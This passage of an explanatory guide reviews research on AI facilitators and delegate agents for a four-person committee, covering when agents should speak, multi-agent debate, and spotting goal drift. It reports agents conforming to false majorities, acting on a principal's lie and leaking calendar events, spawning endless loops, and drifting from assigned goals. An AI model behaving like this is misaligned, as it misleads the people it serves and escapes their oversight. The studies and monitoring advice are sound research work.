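| One agent | Members can tell where every AI message came from | Nobody may catch its mistakes, and members may take its summaries as neutral |
| Several copies of one model | More hands for separate tasks | Shared mistakes that look like independent support, and one set of terms for the whole discussion |
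| Several different models | A better chance that one catches another's mistake | More messages to read, and overlapping training that may still produce the same mistakes |
| No label | Members judge a point without prejudice against AI | They may mistake an agent for a person, and a later discovery could discredit the decision |
| A label | Members know what they are dealing with | Little protection against persuasion |
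| A label, the assignment and the principal's name | Members can compare what the agent does with what it was told | Members may discount true facts, and won't be warned about a goal the agent has misread |

For a committee of four, one labelled agent is the sensible choice. Leaving out a second is a precaution, since nobody has tested one agent against two in a meeting like this. But there should be a reason to add one, and the most obvious reason, to check the first agent, doesn't require the second to join the discussion. Before anyone mentions amounts, Ruth can give a model from a different vendor the committee's list of facts and ask it once what important question is still open. She would have to test that model's instructions separately, because models differ in which parts of an assignment they follow.

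The label should appear beside every message and name the principal, as in "AI facilitator, added by Ruth". Ruth should post the agent's full assignment before the meeting, while there is still time to change it. When the meeting starts, she should ask whether anyone else has connected an agent or is using one to write messages, because each member who does so may know only about their own and nobody knows how many there are in total.

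Members can still consult assistants privately. If Omar's assistant suggests that a roof patch would cost $10,000, he can put that to the committee himself, say where the figure came from, and answer for it when Tomas asks whether the builder would agree.

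## Deciding when the agent should speak

Ruth's assignment lets the agent speak at minute 10, at minute 30 and whenever someone addresses it by name. This keeps it from interrupting, but if Omar misquotes a price, the agent has to let the mistake pass. Ruth could instead allow it to speak whenever it has something useful to add, but it would then need a way to judge whether a useful remark is worth everyone's time.

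### What a contribution costs

The total time a contribution takes from a group is the time each person spends on it multiplied by the number of people who must attend to it. Suppose a facilitator writes 538 words during a five-minute chat among three people, roughly what the wordier facilitators produced in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. At an assumed 240 words a minute, each person needs about 2.2 minutes to read them. The group therefore spends 6.7 of its 15 person-minutes reading the facilitator's messages, which leaves little more than half for reading each other's messages, thinking and typing.

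Listeners can't skim speech, so a ten-second remark to a committee of four takes up 40 person-seconds, even if three of them learn nothing from it.

The agent should speak if the expected benefit of speaking exceeds the harm and waiting would not be better. The expected benefit is the value of the contribution multiplied by the chance that it is both correct and something the group would otherwise miss.

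Suppose the playground supplier has quoted $28,000, but Omar tells the committee $18,000. The agent can correct this in ten seconds. If the mistake stands, the four members will have to meet for another ten minutes next week, which is 60 times as long. Speaking now is therefore better than never speaking if there is more than a one-in-sixty chance that nobody else will notice. But if there is a 60% chance that Ruth or Lena will correct Omar in the next remark or two, waiting is better still, because the agent probably won't need to speak, and if it does, the correction will be nearly as useful.

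But an agent that acted on every one-in-sixty chance would nearly always interrupt for nothing. Besides losing time, the group may start to ignore the agent, as happened in the escape-room experiment, and would then also miss the correction that matters. The agent should therefore need a better chance than the time alone suggests before it speaks, though it is hard to say how much better. The hiring facilitator followed a rule of this kind, but it used the model's own estimate of usefulness instead of minutes and spoke only when that score passed 70.

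The opposite error, needless silence, is harder to notice because nobody complains when the agent fails to offer a correction. It can also be common, as it was with the raw-transcript delegate that Khan and colleagues compared with CAPA.

### Relevant but too early

Language models are bad at waiting. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about a research topic or a trip they might take. Afterwards the participants wrote factual messages that would have helped them, such as a price or a definition. For each message, group members marked the best moment for an AI to post it and the earliest and latest acceptable moments. Fifteen models then went through the conversations one turn at a time, deciding after each turn whether to post.

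The models posted before anyone's acceptable window had opened in 46.4% of cases, and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. They hit a moment that someone had marked as ideal 19.0% of the time. When the same models could see the whole conversation first, they chose an ideal moment 57.8% of the time, so they could recognise a good moment in hindsight. People who had not taken part in the chats also found the live task hard, hitting an ideal moment 23.7% of the time and posting too early 39.7% of the time.

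The models' written reasoning suggests that they spoke too early because they rarely considered waiting. In 92.8% of their justifications for posting, they argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and in 0.14% they considered whether a later moment might be better. Their chance of posting too early also grew with each turn, because they had to decide again every time and could not reverse a decision to post. If the window for speaking opens after 20 turns, a model that wrongly decides to post at only 3% of turns will speak too early 46% of the time.

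A live agent has some leeway in when it speaks. All members agreed on the ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, but 77% had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. These shared windows were typically three turns long. The experiment is less informative about whether an agent should speak at all, because participants had written the messages to be useful and rarely thought one should be left out.

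An agent can be made to consider waiting by separating having a thought from voicing it. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) applies this idea to agents that play Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. Under a framework called Inner Thoughts, an agent forms private thoughts during the conversation and scores its motivation to express each one. This is useful in Werewolf because a player may do well to delay an accusation until another player's story has settled. Ruth's agent could hold back in the same way, but she would have to trust its scores.

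### How Jarvis decides

*Jarvis* (Hiraki et al., 2026) relies less on the model's judgement. The agent reads a document that the group shared beforehand, then joins a Zoom call and speaks aloud. Unless someone asks it a question, it speaks only when the group gets something in the document wrong or needs a fact that the document contains. A small open model does the reading, and ordinary code checks the model's output, so one mistaken judgement isn't enough to make Jarvis speak.

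Suppose Ruth has uploaded the playground supplier's quote, and Omar says that the playground will cost $18,000.

1. A monitor classifies each new remark. It looks for a wrong fact, a missing fact or a claim that someone has wrongly attributed to the document. Here it records a wrong fact about the playground's price, along with the number of the sentence that gives the right one.
2. A separate check looks for signs that the group has corrected an earlier problem. If Ruth says "No, it's $28,000", the model reports the problem as solved, and the program confirms that the right figure appears in the last three turns. A question such as "Isn't it $28,000?" does not count.
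3. A ledger lists the problems that are still open and counts how often the monitor has flagged each one. Omar's remark sets the count to one. If Lena says "$18,000 for the playground leaves $42,000", the count rises to two.
4. The gate opens when the count reaches two, provided that nobody has corrected the mistake and Jarvis hasn't just dealt with the same point.
5. The model writes a correction of at most 25 words and ties it to a numbered sentence in the document. Jarvis might say that the quote gives $28,000 and that the figure is on page 2. If the model can't cite a sentence, Jarvis stays silent.

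Jarvis then waits for about two seconds of silence before it speaks, and stops if someone talks over it for half a second. An experimenter interrupted it 54 times, and it stopped 51 times.

### What patience gains and loses

Oh and colleagues first tested these decisions on artificial conversations. Language models wrote discussions between two researchers about each of 180 research papers, with questions and errors planted at known points.

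| What happened in the conversation | Cases | What Jarvis did |
|---|---|---|
| The speakers corrected their own error or answered their own question | 1,440 | Stayed silent in 97% |
| Nobody answered a question that the paper answers | 1,800 | Intervened in 91% |
| A false statement went uncorrected | 720 | Intervened in 77% |

The waiting period and the check for self-correction made a large difference. Without them, Jarvis spoke first in 80% of the cases where a speaker was about to correct themselves. They also led to some needless silence. In 44 of the 720 cases with an uncorrected false statement, the gate waited for the problem to come up again and never returned to it. Most of the other misses involved facts from a different paper, which Jarvis could not look up.

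The artificial conversations suited this design. Speakers corrected themselves as often as they left a false statement uncorrected, so waiting was often the right choice. The two cases were also easy to tell apart, because the other speaker gave only a short reply before a self-correction but spent two turns accepting an error that went uncorrected. Real people are less orderly. Someone may accept Omar's figure, do a sum with it and only then remember the quote.

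The live test involved 23 people in 14 Zoom sessions, each about a paper that the participants had read. A researcher led every session and planted false statements, and participants also made mistakes of their own. Of the 116 errors, Jarvis acted on 71, participants corrected 14 first, and 31 went uncorrected. Jarvis's rate of 61% was well below the 77% in the artificial conversations. It did about as well on the participants' own errors as on the planted ones, which suggests that the planted errors were not especially easy to catch. Of the 164 interventions it prepared for errors and questions together, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right and one was wrong.

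There was less to gain from waiting here than in the artificial conversations, because people corrected so few errors themselves. But we can't tell how many they would have corrected if Jarvis had waited longer.

### Raising a hand

In most of the live test, Jarvis raised a hand on the screen and waited for the session leader to say "Go ahead, agent". All the participants had first tried a version that spoke as soon as it found an opening. Ten preferred the raised hand, 5 preferred direct speech and 8 said it depended. Oh and colleagues describe this as a preference for hand-raising, which is true of the participants who chose one or the other, but there were only 15 of them. Some may also have liked the raised hand better because they had got used to Jarvis by the time they tried it.

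When the agent raises a hand instead of speaking, the others only have to glance at it rather than listen for ten seconds, and a human decides whether it speaks. Raising a hand can also spare people's feelings. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected "over and over". With the raised hand, the agent's pending answer appeared on the screen, so people sometimes read it and made the correction themselves.

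The disadvantage of having the agent ask permission to speak is delay. The typical wait was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than 50 seconds. Nine interventions expired because nobody responded within a minute. One answer about how a device transmits sound arrived after the group had moved on to a survey. If Ruth uses this method, she should ask someone other than the person speaking to watch for the agent's raised hand.

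### When no document settles the matter

Jarvis needs a document that settles the question. Without one, the monitor can't tell an error from an opinion, the check for self-correction has no right answer to look for, and the model has nothing to cite. For example, if Lena says the youth club deserves more than the playground, the supplier's quote can't prove her wrong.

The roof example shows the limitation more clearly. If Ruth asks how long the roof will last and none of the uploaded papers covers this, the monitor classifies the question as unanswerable and Jarvis stays silent. This is correct behaviour for an agent that answers only from documents. But Tomas has heard from a builder about the roof, and a good human facilitator would ask whether anyone knew.

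Documents can also be out of date. Omar may have phoned the supplier that morning and negotiated the price down to $18,000. Jarvis checks only the document, so it would interrupt to correct him even though only he had the right figure. Showing the source helps because Omar could see the date of the quote and explain. In the live test, 21 of the 23 participants preferred to have the cited passage on the screen.

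Members also shouldn't treat the agent's silence as confirmation. About a quarter of the errors in the live test went uncorrected, and an agent that usually speaks up when something is wrong may make people check less carefully themselves.

### Learning the rules from conversations

A facilitator can't look up the answers to most of its decisions, such as when to invite a quiet member to speak. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to learn rules for these decisions from experience. They began with 432 text conversations in which groups of three discussed a policy, negotiated over a small sum of money, or chose a charity. An AI facilitator took part in each conversation, following instructions the researchers had written for that task.

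The method, GUIDE, builds a list of rules for the language model to follow and leaves the model itself unchanged. The list starts empty. In each of 30 rounds, a model reads ten conversations, along with the participants' ratings and comments, and generates lessons about what the facilitator did well or badly. Another step uses these lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules.

The system then tests the old and new lists on moments from other conversations. With each list, a facilitator decides whether to speak or stay silent and cites the rules behind its choice. A language model acting as judge picks the better choice without knowing which list produced it. The system attributes good and bad choices to individual rules, removes rules that are harmful or unused, and draws further lessons from the judge's criticisms.

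The judge can introduce bad rules. Its first version agreed poorly with human judges (a kappa of 0.29), and the system learned from it that a facilitator should intervene at fixed intervals of turns, which no human judge had recommended. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to make it first classify the discussion as productive, confused, stalled or in some other state. Agreement rose to 0.70 on 50 moments that 20 people had assessed. The researchers seem to have used the same 50 moments to guide the revision, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

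The finished list has 53 rules in plain English, which Ruth could read and edit. Several describe a failure by name:

- "Conversational Drag" means continuing to summarise or check for agreement when the group has shown that it wants to move on.
- The "Disruptive Efficiency Trap" means posting a summary just after one member has asked another a question. The facilitator should allow 30 to 45 seconds for an answer.
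- "Alignment Antagonism" means playing devil's advocate while members are enthusiastically finding common ground. The facilitator should ask about practical obstacles instead.

The rule about Alignment Antagonism could hurt Ruth's committee. If four people happily agree on an equal split after five minutes, the rule discourages the agent from questioning their agreement, and the roof may never come up. Other rules on the list require the agent to challenge early agreement that lacks reasons, so the result depends on whether the model classifies the committee as enthusiastic or hasty. The two can look much the same in a transcript. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitator sometimes accepts a quick consensus that the judge would have questioned. Ruth should delete the rule, or add that it applies only after the committee has discussed all three projects.

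### Fewer words, and what they cost

Liu and colleagues then used the list with 154 new groups, who held 462 conversations. The facilitator took 4.0 turns per conversation, down from 5.3 with the original instructions, and wrote 144 words, down from 203. Participants reported less friction and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. Differences in what the groups achieved were not statistically significant.

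This comparison is between two studies run at different times with different participants. The second group expected less from an AI facilitator before they started, which may explain some of the differences in ratings. But both studies used the same tasks and underlying model, and the facilitator's instructions affect the number of words more directly than they affect the ratings.

At 240 words a minute, reading 59 fewer words saves each person only about 15 seconds. If the new rules did improve the conversations, better timing or fewer interruptions are more likely reasons than less reading.

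The new facilitator also seemed to stay silent at times when it should have spoken. Participants rated it lower for making the discussion productive (3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.96), and their lower expectations explained only part of the gap. In the negotiations, the share of deals that left money unallocated, such as a $10 split that added up to $9, rose from 2.3% (3 deals) to 8.7% (12 deals). The increase could be chance, given these small numbers and how many outcomes the researchers compared. But a facilitator should catch such mistakes, and the new one had a rule to do so.

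Liu and colleagues point out that the judge used in training assessed one moment at a time, which could explain this. Silence may be reasonable at each of twenty moments, but a facilitator that stays silent at all twenty gives the group no help. For the arithmetic, at least, Ruth doesn't need an agent that speaks, because a form that adds up the amounts can show that $2,000 of the $60,000 is missing.

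### Displaying or interrupting

A form that shows a total is a passive display, which members can consult or ignore. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Scott and colleagues (2025) compared a passive display with active interruption. They asked 15 employees of a technology company to replay recordings of their own meetings and imagine having an AI tool there. One version of the tool showed the meeting's topics and apparent goals in a sidebar, linked by coloured bands. The other interrupted with a question if the goal was still unclear after five minutes or the discussion had drifted from it. Participants could then vote on whether to stop and discuss the question.

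The display was less disruptive, but six people said they tended to overlook it, and five found it too much to take in during a discussion. The questions got more of a response. Thirteen people began by asking themselves what the meeting was trying to achieve, and some said they would change the order of topics or bring colleagues back to the point. But four found the questions intrusive, and five felt under pressure to answer.

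People also treated the two versions' mistakes differently. Six participants at first accepted the goals in the sidebar as accurate and noticed discrepancies only after the interviewer asked further questions. When an interrupting question was off the mark, people tended to notice and were annoyed. For Ruth, unnoticed mistakes may be a bigger problem than annoyance. If a sidebar lists the committee's goal as "agree on a split", members might accept it without discussion, whereas they would probably argue with an agent that said it aloud.

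Participants were reacting to recordings, so none of them had to deal with a real interruption or with colleagues waiting to speak. They suggested matching the strength of the intervention to the need, with a quiet display most of the time and a direct question only when the group had gone badly off course. Several wanted the organiser to see such a question first and decide whether to put it to the group. Chen, Scott and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but it fits the cost rule well, because a glance at a display disrupts people less than an interruption, and a message to Ruth takes up one person's attention instead of four people's.

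For the committee, it might look like this:

| What happens | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The discussion wanders for two minutes | Nothing |
| The proposed amounts add up to $58,000 | Shows the total beside them, without a message |
| Nobody has mentioned the youth club by minute 20 | Sends Ruth a private note |
| Omar's price contradicts the quote, and nobody has corrected it after two more remarks | Raises a hand and shows the page |
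| Ruth calls a vote before anyone has discussed the condition of the roof | Asks aloud whether anyone knows how long it will last |

Ruth would have to add these permissions to the assignment, which currently forbids most of them. The last row lets the agent interrupt because asking after the committee has voted would be too late. The question takes about five seconds, or 20 person-seconds for the four people, and Tomas can answer it.

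## Limiting discussions in which agents answer one another

Suppose committee members Ruth, Omar, Lena and Tomas each send an agent to a shared chat before they meet, to set a date, gather facts about the three projects and suggest how to divide the $60,000. No person is watching, so nobody notices if the agents go on too long or agree too quickly.

### Why the messages keep coming

People stop talking when they get tired or have somewhere else to be, but agents have no such reason to stop. Each reply can set off more, as happened among Ratliff's HurumoAI agents. If four delegates each answer every message from the others, one greeting brings three replies, then nine more, and a total of 363 after five steps. Real agents often read several messages at once, which slows the growth. But the exchange ends by itself only if each message brings fewer than one reply on average, so each of the three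 recipients must stay silent more than two thirds of the time.

Two agents can't multiply messages like this, but they can keep replying to each other for a long time. If each replies to 99% of the messages it receives, the average exchange lasts 100 messages.

Some loops never appear in the chat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed endless loops in a scan of 6,549 agent projects. That is about 1% of projects, though the scanner may have missed others. Nearly all of the loops could run up the owner's bill. In one, the program requests a plan from the model, fails to read the response and repeats the request without limit. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents respond to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition.

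### Agreement that nobody's judgement supports

An agent doesn't have to live with the consequences of agreeing. If Tomas's agent drops his objection about the roof, Tomas may have to sit under the leak. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term false consensus for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce one another in it. It attributes this to the mistakes that copies of one model share and to agents' tendency to move towards whatever the others seem to think.

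*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how signs of a group view change agents' decisions, using 480 cases in which an agent had to approve something, block it or refer it for review. Four copies of a model decided first alone, then after reading scripted comments that hinted at a group view without stating a vote. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 77.6% of the time alone, 61.2% after the hints and 65.5% after open recommendations. Across nine models, the drop after hints ranged from 13 to 48 percentage points.

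When the agents could see what the others had decided in private, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered to 78.2%. Most models also recovered, but Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. Most private decisions were right, so revealing them pointed the agents to the right answer. The remedy would help less if most agents had started out wrong.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines agreement in longer debates. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks with known answers, in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, mostly with three, five or seven agents. In the usual format, agents answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to four more rounds. Of the 3,543 runs that ended wrongly, 3,211 had lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each of these, tagged what had gone wrong and sorted the tags into types of failure. Software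 grouped the tags that fitted no type, and GPT-4.1-mini reviewed whether the groups justified adding a new type. On a sample of 200 that people also labelled, the automatic labels matched the human ones well (an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

Failures in the exchange were fairly rare. An agent contributed little or nothing in 186 of the 3,211 debates, agents left weak reasoning unchallenged in 156, and they understood the task differently from one another in 98. By contrast, agents agreed too early in 1,913 debates, and in 1,993 they kept to a wrong reading of the question after someone offered a better one.

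These counts don't show what caused the failures, because the coding instructions assumed that each debate had failed. The researchers also had 500 successful debates coded without revealing the outcome. Premature agreement appeared in 20% of those, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same subjects. The difference in coding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But communication errors were more common in the successful debates, so an agent that adds little may be a nuisance without making the answer worse.

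Increasing the number of agents from three to seven also did not significantly reduce failures, and the share of debates that lost a correct minority answer rose from 11% to 18%. Giving agents access to source documents helped far more, cutting failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The agents' confidence did not show when they should stop, since it rose by 10 points in debates that ended wrongly and by 6 in those that ended correctly.

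### What sways an agent that decides

Ruth might have one more agent read the delegates' messages and draw a conclusion. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* by showing it the opinions of five peers, some of which were told to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table gives its accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity where the text didn't settle the answer, so the right reply was that one can't tell.

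| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o decides | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini decides | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

One or two opponents hardly affected o4-mini's answer, but a majority did, even though the model reasons before it answers. The instructions probably contributed, because the deciding agent was told to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed the majority was partly following instructions. Ruth would do better to ask for the answer that the evidence supports.

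The length of an argument also affected accuracy. In one test with Qwen2.5 14B, when a single opponent's argument grew from one sentence (about 58 words) to three paragraphs (about 253), the deciding agent's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.2% on questions whose text contained the answer. On exam questions, the same change lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The effect of style was less consistent. When three opponents stressed their expertise or used formal logic, they misled Qwen2.5 14B more often on exam questions. Those styles and emotional language each lowered its accuracy on the open questions by up to 7 points, but had no effect on questions that the text settled. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was no more vulnerable to any of these styles than to plain arguments. These are old models, and nobody on the committee is likely to order a delegate to argue for a falsehood. Still, giving all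 delegates the same word limit is easy, and it stops one of them from winning by writing more than the others.

### A procedure with roles and an ending

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) gives the discussion a fixed structure to prevent both endless talk and hasty agreement. Of the four agents, the Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger tests assumptions, and the Integrator combines ideas. Each contribution must carry one of 14 labels, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) or "update" (change one's own position). The software rejects contributions that don't fit the format.

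1. Each agent privately writes down its view, concerns and proposals.
2. The system merges duplicates and keeps at most five options.
3. Agents support or challenge each option and add evidence. They may propose new options only before the last round.
4. They revise, merge or drop options, leaving at most three finalists.
5. They score the finalists against set criteria. An agent's scores count for more if it reports high confidence or strong evidence.
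6. Discussion ends if one option leads clearly, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise the agents return to step 3, by default for one more round.
7. If the rounds run out, a fixed sequence of rules picks a winner, starting with the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons.
8. The system records the choice, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next actions and the conditions for reopening the decision.

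The weight step 5 gives to confidence looks like a mistake, given how confident agents became in debates that reached the wrong answer. The record in step 8 is the most useful part for a committee because it shows disagreement that the result alone would not show.

Prakash compared the procedure with plain debate and with a single agent on 45 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all three. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

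| Type of task | Structured procedure | Plain debate | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial information | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| Revising after late evidence | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 |
| Policy | 8.55 | 8.03 | 8.82 |
| Risk analysis | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 |
| Competing valid positions | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.87 |
| Software architecture | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| Routine | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |

On the non-routine tasks, the procedure beat plain debate by an average of 0.95 points. Well over half of that gain comes from the ten software architecture tasks, where plain debate did unusually badly. Without them, the lead shrinks to about 0.5.

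A single agent did better than the procedure in every category except combining partial information, which has only five tasks. Prakash calls these hidden-profile tasks, but the published pseudocode gives all four agents the same problem statement. Unlike Tomas, none of them seems to have held a fact that the others lacked.

On routine tasks, the agents invented tensions and overcomplicated their answers. The procedure also used about 62 times as many tokens (the word fragments vendors charge for) as a single agent. Scores did not fall when Prakash removed the roles, the labels or the rules for closing, one at a time, so the experiment can't show which part helped.

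Prakash warns of two further failures. In sessions of three or more rounds, a Challenger may drift from its role and start making proposals. It may also soften its objections from round to round until the group appears to agree. Both are plausible, but Prakash does not report how often either occurred, and the sessions lasted only 1.5 rounds on average.

The rules had to force a decision in 51% of sessions. If the default limit of two rounds applied throughout, about half the sessions ended after one round, and a second round rarely settled the others.

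### Agents booking a meeting

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings, giving each agent the calendar of the person it represented. In the simplest version, a student's agent had to book a half-hour meeting with a professor's agent. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, they succeeded in all ten runs but sent an average of 162 messages per run, because they kept thanking each other after the booking. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, the average was 19 messages, and nine of the ten runs succeeded.

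Scheduling a group meeting was harder. The professor's agent had to find one time for five teaching assistants, and the table shows the results, again from ten runs per arrangement.

| How the agents communicated | All GPT-5.4 | Professor's agent on Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Private chats, separate memory for each | 30% success, 242 messages | 0% success, 126 messages |
| Private chats, one memory for all | 50% success, 237 messages | 90% success, 204 messages |
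| One group chat | 60% success, 10 messages | 80% success, 46 messages |

The professor's agent had separate memories, so it answered one assistant without knowing what the others had said, and sometimes gave them different times for the same meeting. The group chat cut the number of messages sharply, partly because one message could reach everyone. But agents still sent replies that had gone out of date because another agent posted something while they were writing.

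Chugh and colleagues then replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but always gave an excuse. In the group chat, the success rate fell from 60% to 10% when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 50% when Claude played the professor. The GPT-5.4 professor often booked the meeting and then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected, while the Claude professor often booked nothing and waited for its principal to decide. Nobody had told either professor how many attendees were enough to hold the meeting or who could postpone it.

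Agents did more damage when a principal lied. When one agent passed on its principal's false claim that the other agent's existing appointment had been cancelled, pairs using only GPT-5.4 acted on the claim in every run. Pairs that included Claude did so in 20 to 30% of runs, though the researchers had refined the attack by testing it on GPT-5.4. In a separate test, students' agents asked a professor's agent about its availability, and it named the events on its calendar in every run.

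Chugh and colleagues propose shared rules about who may speak next, when to stop, what counts as a quorum and who may postpone. They have not yet tested these rules.

### Limits for the committee's delegates

Ruth should first decide which questions need discussion. Choosing a date doesn't, because each delegate can submit a list of free times, without saying what fills the rest of the schedule, and a simple program can find the overlap. Gathering facts needs little discussion, since each delegate can send a list of its facts privately and a program can put the four lists side by side.

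The members themselves need to discuss how to divide the $60,000, because the decision depends largely on values and Tomas's delegate has no authority to accept a figure. If four delegates agreed on an equal split, it would look as though four members had agreed to it.

The remaining case is when agents contradict each other, such as when Omar's delegate says the playground will cost $18,000 and Lena's delegate says $28,000. A short exchange is worthwhile here because one of them may have a newer quote.

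| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rounds | Private lists first, then at most two rounds of replies |
| Messages | One per delegate per round, up to 80 words |
| Money | $3 for everything the delegates do, including work outside the chat |
| New information | Stop after any round that adds no fact with a source and corrects none |
| Quorum | Go ahead with three lists if the fourth hasn't arrived by Thursday noon |
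| Closer | Ruth, with software that closes the chat when any limit is reached |

The limit of two rounds has some support. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth, counting the agents' first answers as a round, and that later rounds mainly used more computation. Stopping after the third round, which allows two exchanges, worked as well as more complex stopping rules. The questions debated had right answers, as does the question of what a playground costs.

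Four lists, eight replies and a closing message make 13 messages. Ratliff's HurumoAI agents cost roughly 20 cents a message while planning their offsite, and at that rate the 13 messages would cost about $2.60. The separate spending limit is meant to stop hidden loops, in which an agent can call a model hundreds of times before it posts anything.

The test for new information should not depend on whether agents agree, because they can reach consensus without learning anything. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) treats stopping at consensus as a failure in its own right. *HCP-MAD* (2026) instead ends a debate between two agents when they swap answers or stay deadlocked. For the committee, "the supplier's quote of 3 March gives $28,000" would count as new, but "I agree that the higher figure is more prudent" would not. Requiring a source makes it harder for an agent to prolong the discussion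 by rephrasing old points.

The software should disconnect the delegates before it posts the closing message, or they may reply to thank it. *POIROT* (2026) requires an agent investigating failures to vote immediately if it hasn't done so after eight model calls. Ruth's delegates don't need to vote. If they still disagree about the price, the record should give both figures with their sources, and the question should go on the agenda. Having an agent choose between the figures would add a risk, because failures by a moderator or in the chain of command appeared in 43% of the failed debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

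None of these limits will bring out a fact that a member never gave to a delegate. If Tomas leaves the builder's warning out of his briefing, his delegate can't mention it, however many rounds the discussion lasts. Before the delegates start, Ruth should therefore use a short form to ask each member what they know about the condition of the roof.

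## Detecting during the meeting that an agent has the wrong goal

The members are now meeting in person with one labelled agent as facilitator, and someone has to notice if it starts pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose it says at minute 22 that an equal split seems to have everyone's support. It may be pushing for agreement again, or it may be answering Lena, who had just asked where things stood. Ruth has a few seconds to decide whether to look into it, while also following an argument about swings.

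### Signs that also occur in good meetings

An agent with the wrong goal can reveal it in several ways, but each of them also has an innocent version.

| What the agent does | When this is healthy | What Ruth can check |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a topic the group has left | Someone has learned something new about it | Whether the agent adds a fact |
| Repeats a proposal | Nobody responded the first time | Whether it takes account of objections |
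| Presses the group to finish | Time is short and the group has covered every project | The clock and the agenda |
| Claims authority, as in "the committee has decided" | A vote has settled the matter | The minutes |
| Changes its role, for instance from facilitator to advocate | Human members often switch between running a discussion and arguing | The assignment |

Claims of authority and changes of role are the easiest signs to check, because Ruth can compare them with her written assignment. It forbids the agent to propose a division or declare a decision made, so a single instance is a breach. The other signs require judgement, because a member who keeps returning to the roof may be wasting time or may, like Tomas, have a good reason to raise it.

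In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied debates among three AI agents, scoring the group's answer after each of seven rounds. They said a debate had drifted if the answer got worse. For example, if the answer scored 0.8 after round two and 0.5 after round five, the drift was −0.3. Between 7% and 89% of debates drifted at some point, depending on the task.

Eight people then examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress, such as repetition or circular discussion, in 60 debates, and poor feedback, including too much criticism or too much agreement, in 45. Agents had strayed from the task or ignored instructions in 35. They found none of the listed faults in 29.

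Because all 170 debates had drifted, these counts don't show how often the same faults occur in debates that go well. Some are clearly common there too. In 99% of the debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, so a monitor that flagged quick agreement would have flagged nearly all of them.

A wrong goal can also show up as a missing step. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, studied 473 sessions in which a voice agent led older adults through exercises with required steps. The agent's main fault was skipping steps, and it seldom strayed into something else. These were one-to-one conversations, but a facilitator could fail in the same way by never holding the round of questions at minute 10, and nobody would notice because nothing odd would happen. Ruth should therefore keep a short list of what the agent must do and tick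 off each item.

### Measuring drift from turn to turn

An agent may start with the wrong goal or lose the right one along the way. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides goal drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the text the agent is working with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent attaches it to the wrong object. The committee's agent would show commitment drift if it stopped asking what members know. It would show binding drift if it kept asking about "the roof" but counted a remark about the youth club's roof as the answer. Repeating the goal could fix commitment drift, but to fix binding drift somebody has to tell the agent which roof is meant.

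To measure drift, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. They compared the tested model's probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where q is the tested model's probability for a token, p is the reference model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the next word can only be "ask" or "propose". If the reference model gives them 90% and 10% and the tested model gives each 50%, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero.

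In one test, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. For the simulated customers, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings of their replies by 16 to 27%.

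Dongre and colleagues also estimated the level at which drift settles. They fitted a line, change = a + bD, to the change in divergence (D) from one turn to the next. Drift settles where the change is zero, at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the level was 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6. But for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, so these estimates are rough and are of little use for predicting drift in a 40-minute meeting.

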